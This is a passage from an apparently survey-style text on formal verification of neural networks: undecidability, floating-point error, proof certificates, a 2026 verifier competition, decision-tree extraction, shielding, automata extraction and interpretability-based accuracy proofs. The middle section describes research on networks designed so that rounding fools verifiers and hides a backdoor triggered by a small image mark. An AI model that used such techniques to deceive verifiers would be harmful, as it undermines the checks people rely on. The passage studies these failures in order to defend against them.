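Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, raise a different problem because their inputs vary in length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which read a whole sequence of symbols and return a value. It examines whether any input makes a given encoder return 1. For example, if a spam filter returns 1 for the messages it accepts, proving that it never accepts a message with a certain pattern means proving that no message with that pattern makes it return 1.

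Sälzer and colleagues proved this question undecidable for a class of encoders common in theoretical research. The proof uses a puzzle in which only certain tiles may lie next to each other. No algorithm can determine, for every set of tiles, whether a valid arrangement with given first and last tiles exists. They show how to build, for any set of tiles, a four-layer encoder that returns 1 exactly when its input describes a valid arrangement. An algorithm that could decide the question for all encoders would therefore solve every tile puzzle. The result still holds if the number of bits in the encoder's calculations grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

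Limiting the length of the input makes the question decidable again, because it leaves only finitely many inputs to try. Fixing the number of bits in every calculation, as real computers do, also works. An encoder with fixed precision can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so one can cut pieces out of a very long input without changing the result. Therefore, if any input makes the encoder return 1, so does one below a certain length, and an algorithm can check every input below that length.

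That length can be exponential in the size of the encoder. For fixed-precision encoders with no restriction on how they treat positions, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly. Trying every input is infeasible even with a strict limit on length, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces gives 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 100 pieces.

The undecidability proof also depends on a simplified form of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different positions. This form, called hardmax, gives weight only to the positions with the highest score. Practical transformers use softmax, which is based on exponentials and gives every position some weight. It is unknown whether the proof can be adapted to softmax.

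### Real numbers and the computer on board

Fixed precision makes more questions decidable, but it also undermines proofs about real numbers. A computer usually stores a number with about 7 or 16 significant digits and rounds after each operation. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. In double precision, a computer that works from left to right returns 0, because 10²⁰ + 2020 rounds to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first, it returns 2020.

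Rounding can affect both the verifier and the network. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations from the original ones if the error exceeded one millionth. According to Katz and colleagues, this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness, so each "holds" in the table above is also subject to this uncertainty.

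In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found errors of this kind in practice. They used networks trained to recognise digits and small photographs despite slight changes to the image. MIPVerify reported that, for certain images, no change within a given limit could alter the network's answer. They then ran the networks on ordinary processors and graphics chips, using five programs for the same calculation. For each program, they found a changed image within the limit that received a different answer.

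These images are arguably contrived, because Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of each original image until the network was only just robust according to MIPVerify, so a tiny rounding error was enough to change the result. For a network trained in good faith, a proved limit on the rounding error would solve the problem, because the verifier could require the correct answer's score to exceed every other score by more than that limit. Jia and Rinard warn that an ad hoc patch is no substitute for modelling the arithmetic correctly.

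The objection fails if the network's designer wants to deceive the verifier. Zombori and colleagues designed networks in which rounding completely changes the answer. They tested 8,500 variants of the simplest design, and MIPVerify wrongly reported all of them as robust with each of three optimisation solvers. They also showed that such a design can hide a backdoor in an otherwise normal network. The combined network gets the same verification results as the original, but a small mark in the image triggers whatever behaviour the designer chose. Very small random changes to the weights defeat this attack, though Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

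An attacker can design a network that behaves as verified in exact arithmetic and on most computers but reverses its answers in one particular computing environment. Even a sound verifier that rounds carefully will approve this network, because its proof is correct for the mathematical network but doesn't apply to the program that runs.

Zombori and colleagues conclude that verifiers should check the network as computers actually run it, including the order in which they add numbers. This seems right for a regulator who receives a network from an untrusted supplier, but it is much harder because a new chip or software library can change the order, and the proof would then have to change too. The engineers who trained the ACAS Xu networks had no reason to hide anything, so their main risk is a result that was already close to the limit.

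### Proofs that a second program can check

Like a SAT solver, the verifier can produce a certificate so that its result can be checked. For the two-unit network above, the certificate would record the split at *x* = 1 and how to combine the constraints in each case. In the first case, adding *y* = *x* and *x* ≤ 1 gives *y* ≤ 1, which contradicts *y* > 1. By Farkas' lemma, the inequalities in any unsolvable linear list can be multiplied by suitable numbers and added to give an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

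Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce such proofs. Researchers have written a checker for them in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, and used Imandra to prove the checker correct. The checker uses exact arithmetic, so rounding errors in Marabou cannot lead the checker to accept a false claim.

The main drawback is the certificate's size. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits to prove property 1 for 41 networks, and a certificate would need a set of multipliers for about as many cases. An exact checker also confirms a claim only about the network computed in exact arithmetic, so it corrects for the verifier's rounding but not for rounding in the aircraft's computer.

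*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second problem by defining neural networks in Lean with both exact and finite-precision arithmetic. Users can then state in Lean how a network's rounded results relate to its exact ones, and Lean can also check certificates from bound propagation. The system can run networks on graphics chips too, but that code is outside Lean, behind an explicitly marked boundary, and remains part of the trusted base. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also deals with the rounded calculation, using Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

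### The 2026 verifier competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the July 2026 round, in which 13 verifiers took part. The best ones combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound and run on graphics chips. The winner, α,β-CROWN, optimises its bounding lines numerically. In the two-unit example, it would find the line that proves *y* ≤ 1.

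Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. This table shows results for six of the verifiers on the main group of benchmarks.

| Verifier | Place | Properties proved | Violations found | Wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | none |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | none |
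| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 11 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Agate is an early prototype, but nnenum and NeuralSAT are established tools, and 3% to 4% of each tool's definite verdicts fall in the last column. Some of these verdicts may be correct reports of a violation without a usable example.

The last column probably misses some false proofs, because the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input, and the organisers run the network on it. If the input violates the property, every verifier that claimed a proof was wrong. But if a property is false and no verifier finds a violation, nobody notices the false proofs.

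The organisers have also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years they accepted a violation even if its input lay slightly outside the stated region, so a proof and a violation of the same property could both count as correct. In 2026, the input had to lie exactly within the region. If the network's output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still got its points, but the result did not count against verifiers that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference calculation also uses rounded numbers, so how borderline cases are classified still depends on the software that runs the network.

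Vibecheck's second place is remarkable because its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote it from loosely worded instructions. It had no recorded errors, but that is weaker evidence than a proof that the program is sound. People may not have read all of its code, but they would not need to if its results came with certificates. The organisers say a longer-term goal is to require a checkable proof whenever a verifier reports that a property holds.

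The competition also shows how much faster verifiers have become. The time limits for a benchmark's properties can total at most six hours, for example 100 properties with 3.6 minutes each. One benchmark still uses the ACAS Xu networks, for which Reluplex needed over 100 hours on property 1 alone. Better hardware explains part of the difference. Other benchmarks include VGG-16, an image-recognition network with about 138 million weights, and small vision transformers.

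The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the size of the input region matters at least as much. In one test by Katz and colleagues on an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same if each input changes by at most 0.01. With a limit of 0.1, it took four hours. A new benchmark in 2026 uses six image networks trained to be easier to verify. Each pixel can change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, and for some networks by only 1 or 2. Even so, 18 of the benchmark's 60 properties are ones that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

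If a network is too large for these methods, engineers can verify a simpler stand-in or try to base a proof on an explanation of how the network works.

They can also accept a certificate that might be wrong with a small, known probability. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer, called the smoothed answer. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ* and the most frequent answer has probability *p* > 1/2, no change to the input smaller than *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. For *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, this distance is about 1.16. The theorem holds for every change within the distance, but *p* is unknown, so one has to estimate a lower limit for it from a sample.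 If that limit is correct with 99.9% confidence, so is the certificate. The method doesn't need access to the network's structure and therefore works for very large networks, but it certifies only the smoothed answers, each of which takes many runs of the network.

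## Control policies replaced by decision trees that can be verified

The proofs about ACAS Xu cover single advisories, not whole flights. Proving that a controller stays safe over many steps is harder. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) make it easier by replacing the neural network with a simpler model, a decision tree.

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one measurement with a fixed number, such as "Is the ball's height below 5?" Every path through the questions ends in an action, and the conditions along it are linear inequalities, so a solver can treat each path as one linear case. A tree with 769 nodes (questions and endpoints) has only 385 paths, while the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases.

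Reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, works well for training neural networks on control tasks but poorly for training decision trees. On cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, an older method that trains a tree this way scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. Bastani and colleagues therefore train a network first and then copy its behaviour into a tree.

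### How VIPER grows a tree

Their algorithm, VIPER, starts from a trained policy, the rule by which the network picks an action in each state. It works in rounds:

1. Run the network on the task, and record each state it reaches and the action it chooses there.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the network's action from the state.
3. Run the tree on the task. Its mistakes lead to states that the network would rarely reach. Record these states too, each with the action the network would have chosen.
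4. Train a new tree on all the data so far, and go back to step 3.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in tests.

Step 3 comes from an earlier algorithm, DAGGER. Without this step, the training data would contain only well-played games and no examples of how to recover from the tree's own errors.

VIPER weights each state in the training data by the total reward expected from following the network minus the reward expected after the worst possible action. Suppose following the network is worth 200 points in each of two states, and the worst action leads to 198 points in the first and 10 in the second. The weights are then 2 and 190, so the second state appears in the training data about 95 times as often as the first.

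Bastani and colleagues justify the weights with an example in which counting disagreements with the best policy would rank two other policies in the wrong order. The setting is essentially a corridor with a large prize behind a side door near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The best policy walks left and takes the door. A policy that always walks left agrees with it at every step but one, yet misses the door and gets nothing, while a policy that always walks right disagrees at almost every step and gets nearly the full reward.

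The weights also make the trees much smaller. To play the Atari game Pong perfectly, DAGGER needed a tree with 7,967 nodes and VIPER needed 769. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that even VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires.

### Two games of Pong and a pole on a cart

The most complete proof concerns a toy version of Pong, in which the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to stop a bouncing ball from escaping. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. The SMT solver Z3 then looked for a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and fails to return there within 40 steps. If no such ball exists, the player never loses, however long the game lasts.

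Z3 found that the paddle can swing back and forth and miss the ball when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues traced the fault to a group of states in which the tree's move was clearly bad, and they added a check at the top of the tree to handle them. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also removed the fault, although that changes the game rather than the policy. Z3 proved each repaired version correct in under five seconds.

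"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" had no mathematical model of Atari Pong, so it could not formally state that the player never loses. It checked robustness instead, meaning how far the measurements can change before the tree picks a different action. This took under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states. Reluplex, the verifier used on the aircraft networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. It had to check a separately trained network, because the one that VIPER copied takes images as input. Robustness is a much weaker property than correct play, since a tree can keep choosing the same wrong action when the measurements change.

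On cart-pole, a decision tree with a single question earned the maximum reward. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but the proof covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability, which means that the cart and pole settle at the target position after a small disturbance. They failed because neither the tree nor the network was stable. The reward only required the pole to stay up, so both could earn the maximum reward while wobbling indefinitely. They then extracted another tree from a classical controller, which calculates its actions from a model of the cart. For this tree, they found an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in a surrounding region, and always decreasing. The calculation took 3.9 seconds and proved stability whenever position, speed, angle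 and rotation all start within 0.03 of zero. Because this tree came from a classical controller, the proof is little evidence that stable trees can be extracted from neural networks.

### The network remains unverified

All these proofs are about the trees and establish little about the original networks. In toy Pong, for example, the network did not miss the ball that the tree missed, but Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing whether the network misses other balls.

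A proof about the tree would also apply to the original policy if someone proved that the two always choose the same action. If the policy is a small ReLU network, a verifier could search for an input on which they differ, but it would normally find one because the tree only approximates the network.

A tree can agree with a network on most steps and still differ from it somewhere in most runs. If the two agree on 99% of steps and disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree throughout a run of 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In practice, disagreements cluster. Without the assumption of independence, the share of runs with complete agreement could be anywhere from 0%, if every run contains exactly one disagreement, to 99%, if all the disagreements fall in one run out of a hundred.

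Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, faced this problem with five simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a grid for three targets. Decision trees, each with about 1,800 questions, matched the networks' actions 97.9% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a random process. It calculated a 0.3% risk of collision, below the permitted 1%.

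They also prove that a network's collision risk is at most the tree's risk plus the number of steps times the rate at which the two disagree. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the bound is 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. For the bound to stay below 1%, the trees would have to match the networks on at least 99.9965% of steps, but trees with 4,200 questions matched them on only 98.3%.

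Farooq and Iqbal therefore rely on simulation. Over 10,000 episodes, the networks collided in 0.2% of cases and the trees in 0.3%. These rates are close partly because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were near each other. The gap was wider for finding all three targets, which the networks did 48.2% of the time and the trees 43.8%.

The simulations are good evidence about the networks, but they would be equally good evidence without the trees, because they already estimate the collision risk directly. Even for the trees, PRISM's figure is not a strict upper limit, because the model replaces neighbouring drones with statistics from 1,000 simulated runs. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal estimate that this could introduce an error of up to 1.68 percentage points. They conclude that the risk still stays well below 1%, but an error that large could put it above 1%. They acknowledge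 that they verify an abstraction and not the networks themselves.

### Using the tree as the controller

The simplest response is to replace the network with the tree, so that the proof applies to the controller in use. The replacement may reduce performance, though it did not in toy Pong or cart-pole. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues' tree scored 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189. That tree had 9,757 nodes, and they did not report any proof about it.

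Readability is another reason people often give for preferring trees, but large trees are hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the rules behind a VIPER tree's decision can always be listed, but that nobody could work through a deep tree by hand. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, study how to prune such trees after extraction. Readability matters when an engineer has to repair a tree, though a solver does not need it. Bastani and colleagues could fix their tree for toy Pong by hand partly because it had only 31 nodes. Any pruning has to come before the proof, since a pruned tree is a different controller.

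### Shielding: a verified program that can overrule the network

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) let the network control the system and use a verified program to intervene when necessary, an approach called shielding.

One of their examples is a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. From the network's behaviour, they derive a program that calculates the motor's action from the angle *η* and the rate of rotation *ω*, for example −12.05*η* − 5.87*ω*. This formula pushes the pendulum back towards the centre. A solver then looks for an invariant, a set of states with three properties:

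- It contains every permitted starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in the set, the program's action leads to another state in the set.

If such a set exists, the program can run forever without reaching an unsafe state. If the solver can't find one set that covers all the starting states, the method divides those states into groups and derives a formula for each group. With a strict limit of 23 degrees on the angle, the pendulum needed three formulas.

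At each step, the shield predicts where the network's action would lead. If the next state lies in the invariant, the network's action goes ahead. If not, the program acts instead, and the invariant guarantees that its action is safe. Shielding avoids the problem of accumulating disagreements because the network and the program can choose different actions at every step without harm, as long as the system stays inside the invariant.

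Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control systems with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven simple systems, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows five of the others. Its last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settled.

| System | Failures without shield | Interventions by shield | Extra running time | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
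|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shield prevented every failure. The last two columns also show that discarding the network would reduce performance, since the self-driving car took 3.5 times as long to settle under the program alone. These programs are much simpler than VIPER's larger trees, which probably explains part of the reduction.

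A shield can also intervene when there is no danger. In the oscillator, about a quarter of the interventions were unnecessary. The solver can prove safety only for some of the safe states, and the shield has to treat all others as dangerous.

With a shield, a network can also stay in use when the safety rules change. When Zhu and colleagues tightened the pendulum's limits to 30 degrees, the old network exceeded them in 41 of 1,000 runs. A new shield prevented all 41 violations by overriding 414 of 5 million decisions, without retraining the network.

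The guarantee depends on the model that predicts the next state. Zhu and colleagues simplify the physics of the pendulum and calculate its motion in steps of a hundredth of a second. They can account for disturbances such as the curvature of a road, but only within limits that someone has to estimate. If a worn motor responds more weakly than the model predicts, the shield may permit an action that leads out of the invariant. VIPER's proof for toy Pong also depends on a model, but the game's rules are known exactly.

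### Questioning a network with L\*

The remaining response is to use the network to find where the simpler copy is wrong. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal memory after each. The copy is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads each symbol, and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end.

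They use L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an unknown automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question: whether the automaton accepts a given word, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher must supply a word on which it fails. For example, the hidden rule might be to accept words in which the number of a's is divisible by three. L\* learns that the empty word is accepted and that "a" and "aa" are not. Nothing so far distinguishes "a" from "aa", so L\* proposes a two-state automaton that accepts only words without any a's. The teacher replies with "aaa". L\* then finds that adding an "a" to "aa" gives an accepted word while adding one to "a" does not, so the two must lead to different states. The next proposal has three states and is correct. With a reliable teacher, L\* always finds the smallest correct automaton.

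A trained network can easily serve as the teacher for questions about single words, because one only has to run it. Nobody knows a practical way to check whether it matches a proposed automaton on every word. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rough automaton by grouping similar states of the network's memory. Whenever the two automata classify a word differently, they run the network on it. If L\*'s proposal was wrong, the word is a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its groups. They stop when the two automata match or time runs out, and they note that a match doesn't prove that either automaton is equivalent to the network.

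The method worked well on small artificial languages. In 36 of 54 experiments, it recovered exactly the language that the network had been trained to recognise.

It was also good at finding networks that had learned the wrong rule. One network had classified simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign. Random sampling found no such mistakes in 400 seconds. But the extraction itself failed, as the last automaton had 134 states and its accuracy on the training examples was close to guessing.

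A word on which the network breaks the intended rule proves that the network is faulty. An automaton for which the search finds no counterexample is still only a well-tested approximation of the network, so a proof about the automaton, like a proof about a VIPER tree, may not hold for the network.

### From recurrent networks to language models

L\* needs a small, fixed alphabet. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that learns from recorded runs instead of queries and can handle very large or infinite alphabets, such as sensor readings.

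Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, approximate a one-layer transformer language model with a weighted automaton, which attaches a number to each transition and can therefore assign a probability to every text. They first rewrite the transformer's attention calculation as a running total that a recurrent network could keep. They then tabulate the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a certain length, and use a standard matrix method to find a small automaton that approximately reproduces the table. The error on short texts depends on how well the automaton fits the table, and longer texts add an error that depends on how probable they are.

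The obstacle is the size of the table. With 26 letters and beginnings and endings of up to five letters, it has about 150 trillion entries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, beginnings and endings of only two pieces would require 10²⁰ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the resources required grow exponentially and that they have not tried the method on a real transformer.

They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's texts follow the same distribution as a given automaton, using only samples from the model. If it worked at scale, it would directly address the gap between proxy and original. However, they claim that, with high probability, the test accepts every model closer than a chosen distance and rejects every model farther away. No finite sample can separate a model just inside the limit from one just outside it, so a correct test would need a margin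 in which either verdict is allowed. A model that passed could also still produce a forbidden text, if it did so rarely enough.

A more practical approach models only an AI agent's actions, not the network's calculations. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small automata from records of language-model agents' steps, based on which step directly followed which. This takes milliseconds. The automata help predict an agent's next step and whether the agent will fail, and a monitor can use them to stop a run early. Such a monitor resembles a shield, but it has no invariant to show that it will stop a run in time and no verified program to take over the task.

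## A small transformer whose accuracy is proved from an account of how it works

VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate a network without examining how the network works, so a proof about the tree establishes little about the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights to work out which algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn such an account into a proof about the network's accuracy. The account lets them avoid checking most of the inputs, and the proof allows for every way the network might depart from the account.

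### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues' network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It is a transformer, like a language model, but it has only one layer and one attention head. It also lacks two standard components, the blocks of ordinary units that follow attention (MLPs) and layer normalisation, which rescales values. That leaves about 8,300 weights. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs.

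For each copy, they prove a lower bound on accuracy, such as "this network gives the right answer on at least 95% of all inputs". A bound of 0% is always true but useless. The closer the bound is to the true accuracy, the tighter it is.

Each proof has two parts. One is a theorem, proved by hand, that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The other is a record of the program running on one network to compute a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They publish the theorems and the code but not the records, and they leave the effects of rounding to later work. The trusted base therefore includes the theorem, the program and the computer's arithmetic.

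The simplest program runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. With four numbers there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, and the run takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. It gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% over the 151 copies. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the network, but it soon becomes impossible as the sequences get longer. There are about a billion sequences of five numbers, 10¹⁸ of ten and 10³⁶ of twenty. For twenty numbers, the proof would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

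### Attend to the largest number and copy it

The network gives each candidate answer *t* a score and outputs the candidate with the highest one. If the input is *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, the score is

direct(*n*₄, *t*) + *a*₁·copy(*n*₁, *t*) + *a*₂·copy(*n*₂, *t*) + *a*₃·copy(*n*₃, *t*) + *a*₄·copy(*n*₄, *t*)

plus small terms that depend on the positions of the numbers. The attention weights *a*₁ to *a*₄ are positive and add up to 1. The part of the network that sets them is the QK circuit, named after its query and key matrices. The OV circuit, named after the output and value matrices, determines how much attending to a number adds to each candidate's score. The direct path is the effect of the last number when it bypasses attention.

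In the trained networks, the QK circuit gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. For the input 10, 12, 3, 11, the 12 gets about 73% of the attention, the 11 gets 21%, the 10 gets 6% and the 3 practically none. The OV circuit mostly copies, so attending fully to a number raises its score by about 22 points more than it raises the other scores on average. In an idealised network with exactly these values, 12 therefore beats 11 by about 11 points. The entries of the direct path are only about 2.5 in size, too small to change the result.

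The lead is much smaller, only about 1.5 points, for 11, 11, 12, 11, where the three 11s together get 47% of the attention, so the small terms can matter. Copying also becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences.

This account explains why the network usually works. To turn it into a proof, Gross and colleagues have to deal with everything it leaves out.

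### From 16.8 million sequences to 178,816 cases

The network is right if it gives the largest number a higher score than every wrong candidate. For each wrong candidate, its score minus the largest number's score is the sum of a direct part, a copying part and a position part, and the proof needs an upper limit on that sum.

The position part is a weighted average, and a weighted average is never more than its largest member:

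*a*₁*p*₁ + *a*₂*p*₂ + *a*₃*p*₃ + *a*₄*p*₄ ≤ max(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄)

Here *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the position terms, and the proof can replace their average by the worst of them. This loosens the bound only slightly because they are all small. The same step for the copying part would reduce the bound on accuracy to 0%, since it would allow the network to put all its attention on a wrong number.

For the copying part, Gross and colleagues prove a subtler inequality. Suppose a sequence contains two different numbers, *x* and *y*, that are neither the largest nor in last place. Two altered sequences can be made by replacing both numbers with *x* or both with *y*. The original's score difference always lies between those of the altered sequences, so the original can't be the worst of the three. For example, to show the network is right on 5, 30, 9, 12, it is enough to check 5, 30, 5, 12 and 9,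 30, 9, 12, with the numbers before the 12 in the least favourable order.

The program therefore only needs to consider sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Its loops cover 178,816 cases, about 94 times fewer than the number of inputs. It also calculates the tables for copying, attention and the direct path once and reuses them. In total it needs about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here, 64 numbers).

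This saving lowers the accuracy that the proof can establish. For example, 3 × 40² = 4,800 sequences end in 12 and have one 40 and two smaller numbers in the other places. Suppose the program confirms the right answer when both smaller numbers are the same and at most 37, but not when both are 38 or both are 39. It then counts as correct only the 3 × 38² = 4,332 sequences whose smaller numbers are both at most 37. It counts the other 468 as wrong, including 40, 38, 5, 12, which the network may well get right. Over the 151 copies, the cubic proof establishes an average accuracy of 95.3%.

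The same method works for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, most with the same vocabulary. They obtained average accuracy bounds of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes.

### A hundred cheaper proofs

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 "sub-cubic" ones that rely more on the account of how the network works. Because attention falls so steeply, a sub-cubic proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst copying behaviour in that group. If a sequence contains a number too close to the largest, the proof counts the network's answer as wrong.

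These proofs also take the worst case of different parts separately, which can make the bound much weaker than necessary. As an invented example, suppose two terms both depend on the largest number in the sequence. If that number is small, the first term is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. If it is large, the first term is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. Their sum is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 − 1 = −1. Moving the second term's average, which is 0 or 10, into the first term fixes this. The first term is then 10 in both cases, the remainder of the second is at least −1, and the bound is 9. Adding this trick to the basic sub-cubic proof doubled the accuracy it could establish, with about the same amount of computation.

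The table shows some of the strategies. The last column is explained below it.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |
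| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 2²² | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |

The proof in the last row covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

### More understanding, shorter proofs

"Unexplained dimensions" are the numbers that a proof has to take directly from the network because the account does not predict them. Brute force treats the network as a black box, so it has to take 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, about a billion numbers. The cubic proof needs only the entries of five tables, about 12,800 numbers. Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, and Gross and colleagues conclude that more understanding makes shorter proofs possible.

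Most of the evidence comes from the two big steps, from brute force to the cubic proof and from the cubic proof to the sub-cubic ones. Among the sub-cubic proofs in the table, the one with the fewest unexplained dimensions takes slightly more operations than the basic version. Gross and colleagues call the overall correlation only suggestive.

A better argument is that they could not find a computationally efficient way to bound the copying table, and they also do not fully understand how the network copies. The network has to distinguish 64 numbers using only 32 internal dimensions, so the copies can't be perfect. Proofs can also reveal something about the network. Replacing the direct path's effect with its average over all last numbers hardly changed the bound, which shows that this effect barely depends on the last number.

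They also found that a more faithful account gives a tighter bound. Several sub-cubic proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. If this were exactly true, every row of the attention table would be a multiple of one fixed row, and the table would have a single component. In the trained networks, the largest component is on average about 620 times as large as the next one, but the ratio varies from copy to copy. The higher the ratio, the better the assumption fits and the higher the bound tends to be.

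The effect is modest. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio explains 41% of the variation in the bounds, and a typical difference in the ratio between two copies goes with a difference of only a few percentage points in the bound. Comparisons are fair only between proofs of the same type, because across all 102 strategies, proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Those proofs simplify the network more and lose more detail.

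### Grading rival explanations

If a faithful account gives a tight bound, researchers can grade an account by how tight its bound is. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used bounds this way to compare explanations that researchers had disagreed about.

Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing two rearrangements in a row has the same effect as doing a single one of the 120. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer and no attention, to take two rearrangements as input and output the combined one. Earlier researchers had proposed two explanations of how such networks work. One is that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. The other is that each hidden unit tests something like whether the combined rearrangement moves a particular object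 to a particular place.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had missed. The networks use small sets of points that every rearrangement permutes, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. For rearrangements of four objects, one such set is the corners of a tetrahedron. If a network followed this scheme exactly, the score of a proposed answer would depend only on how that answer differs from the right one. All 120² = 14,400 inputs would then be equivalent, and a single run would show whether the network answers all of them correctly.

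Real networks follow the scheme only approximately, so the proof goes through an idealised network:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
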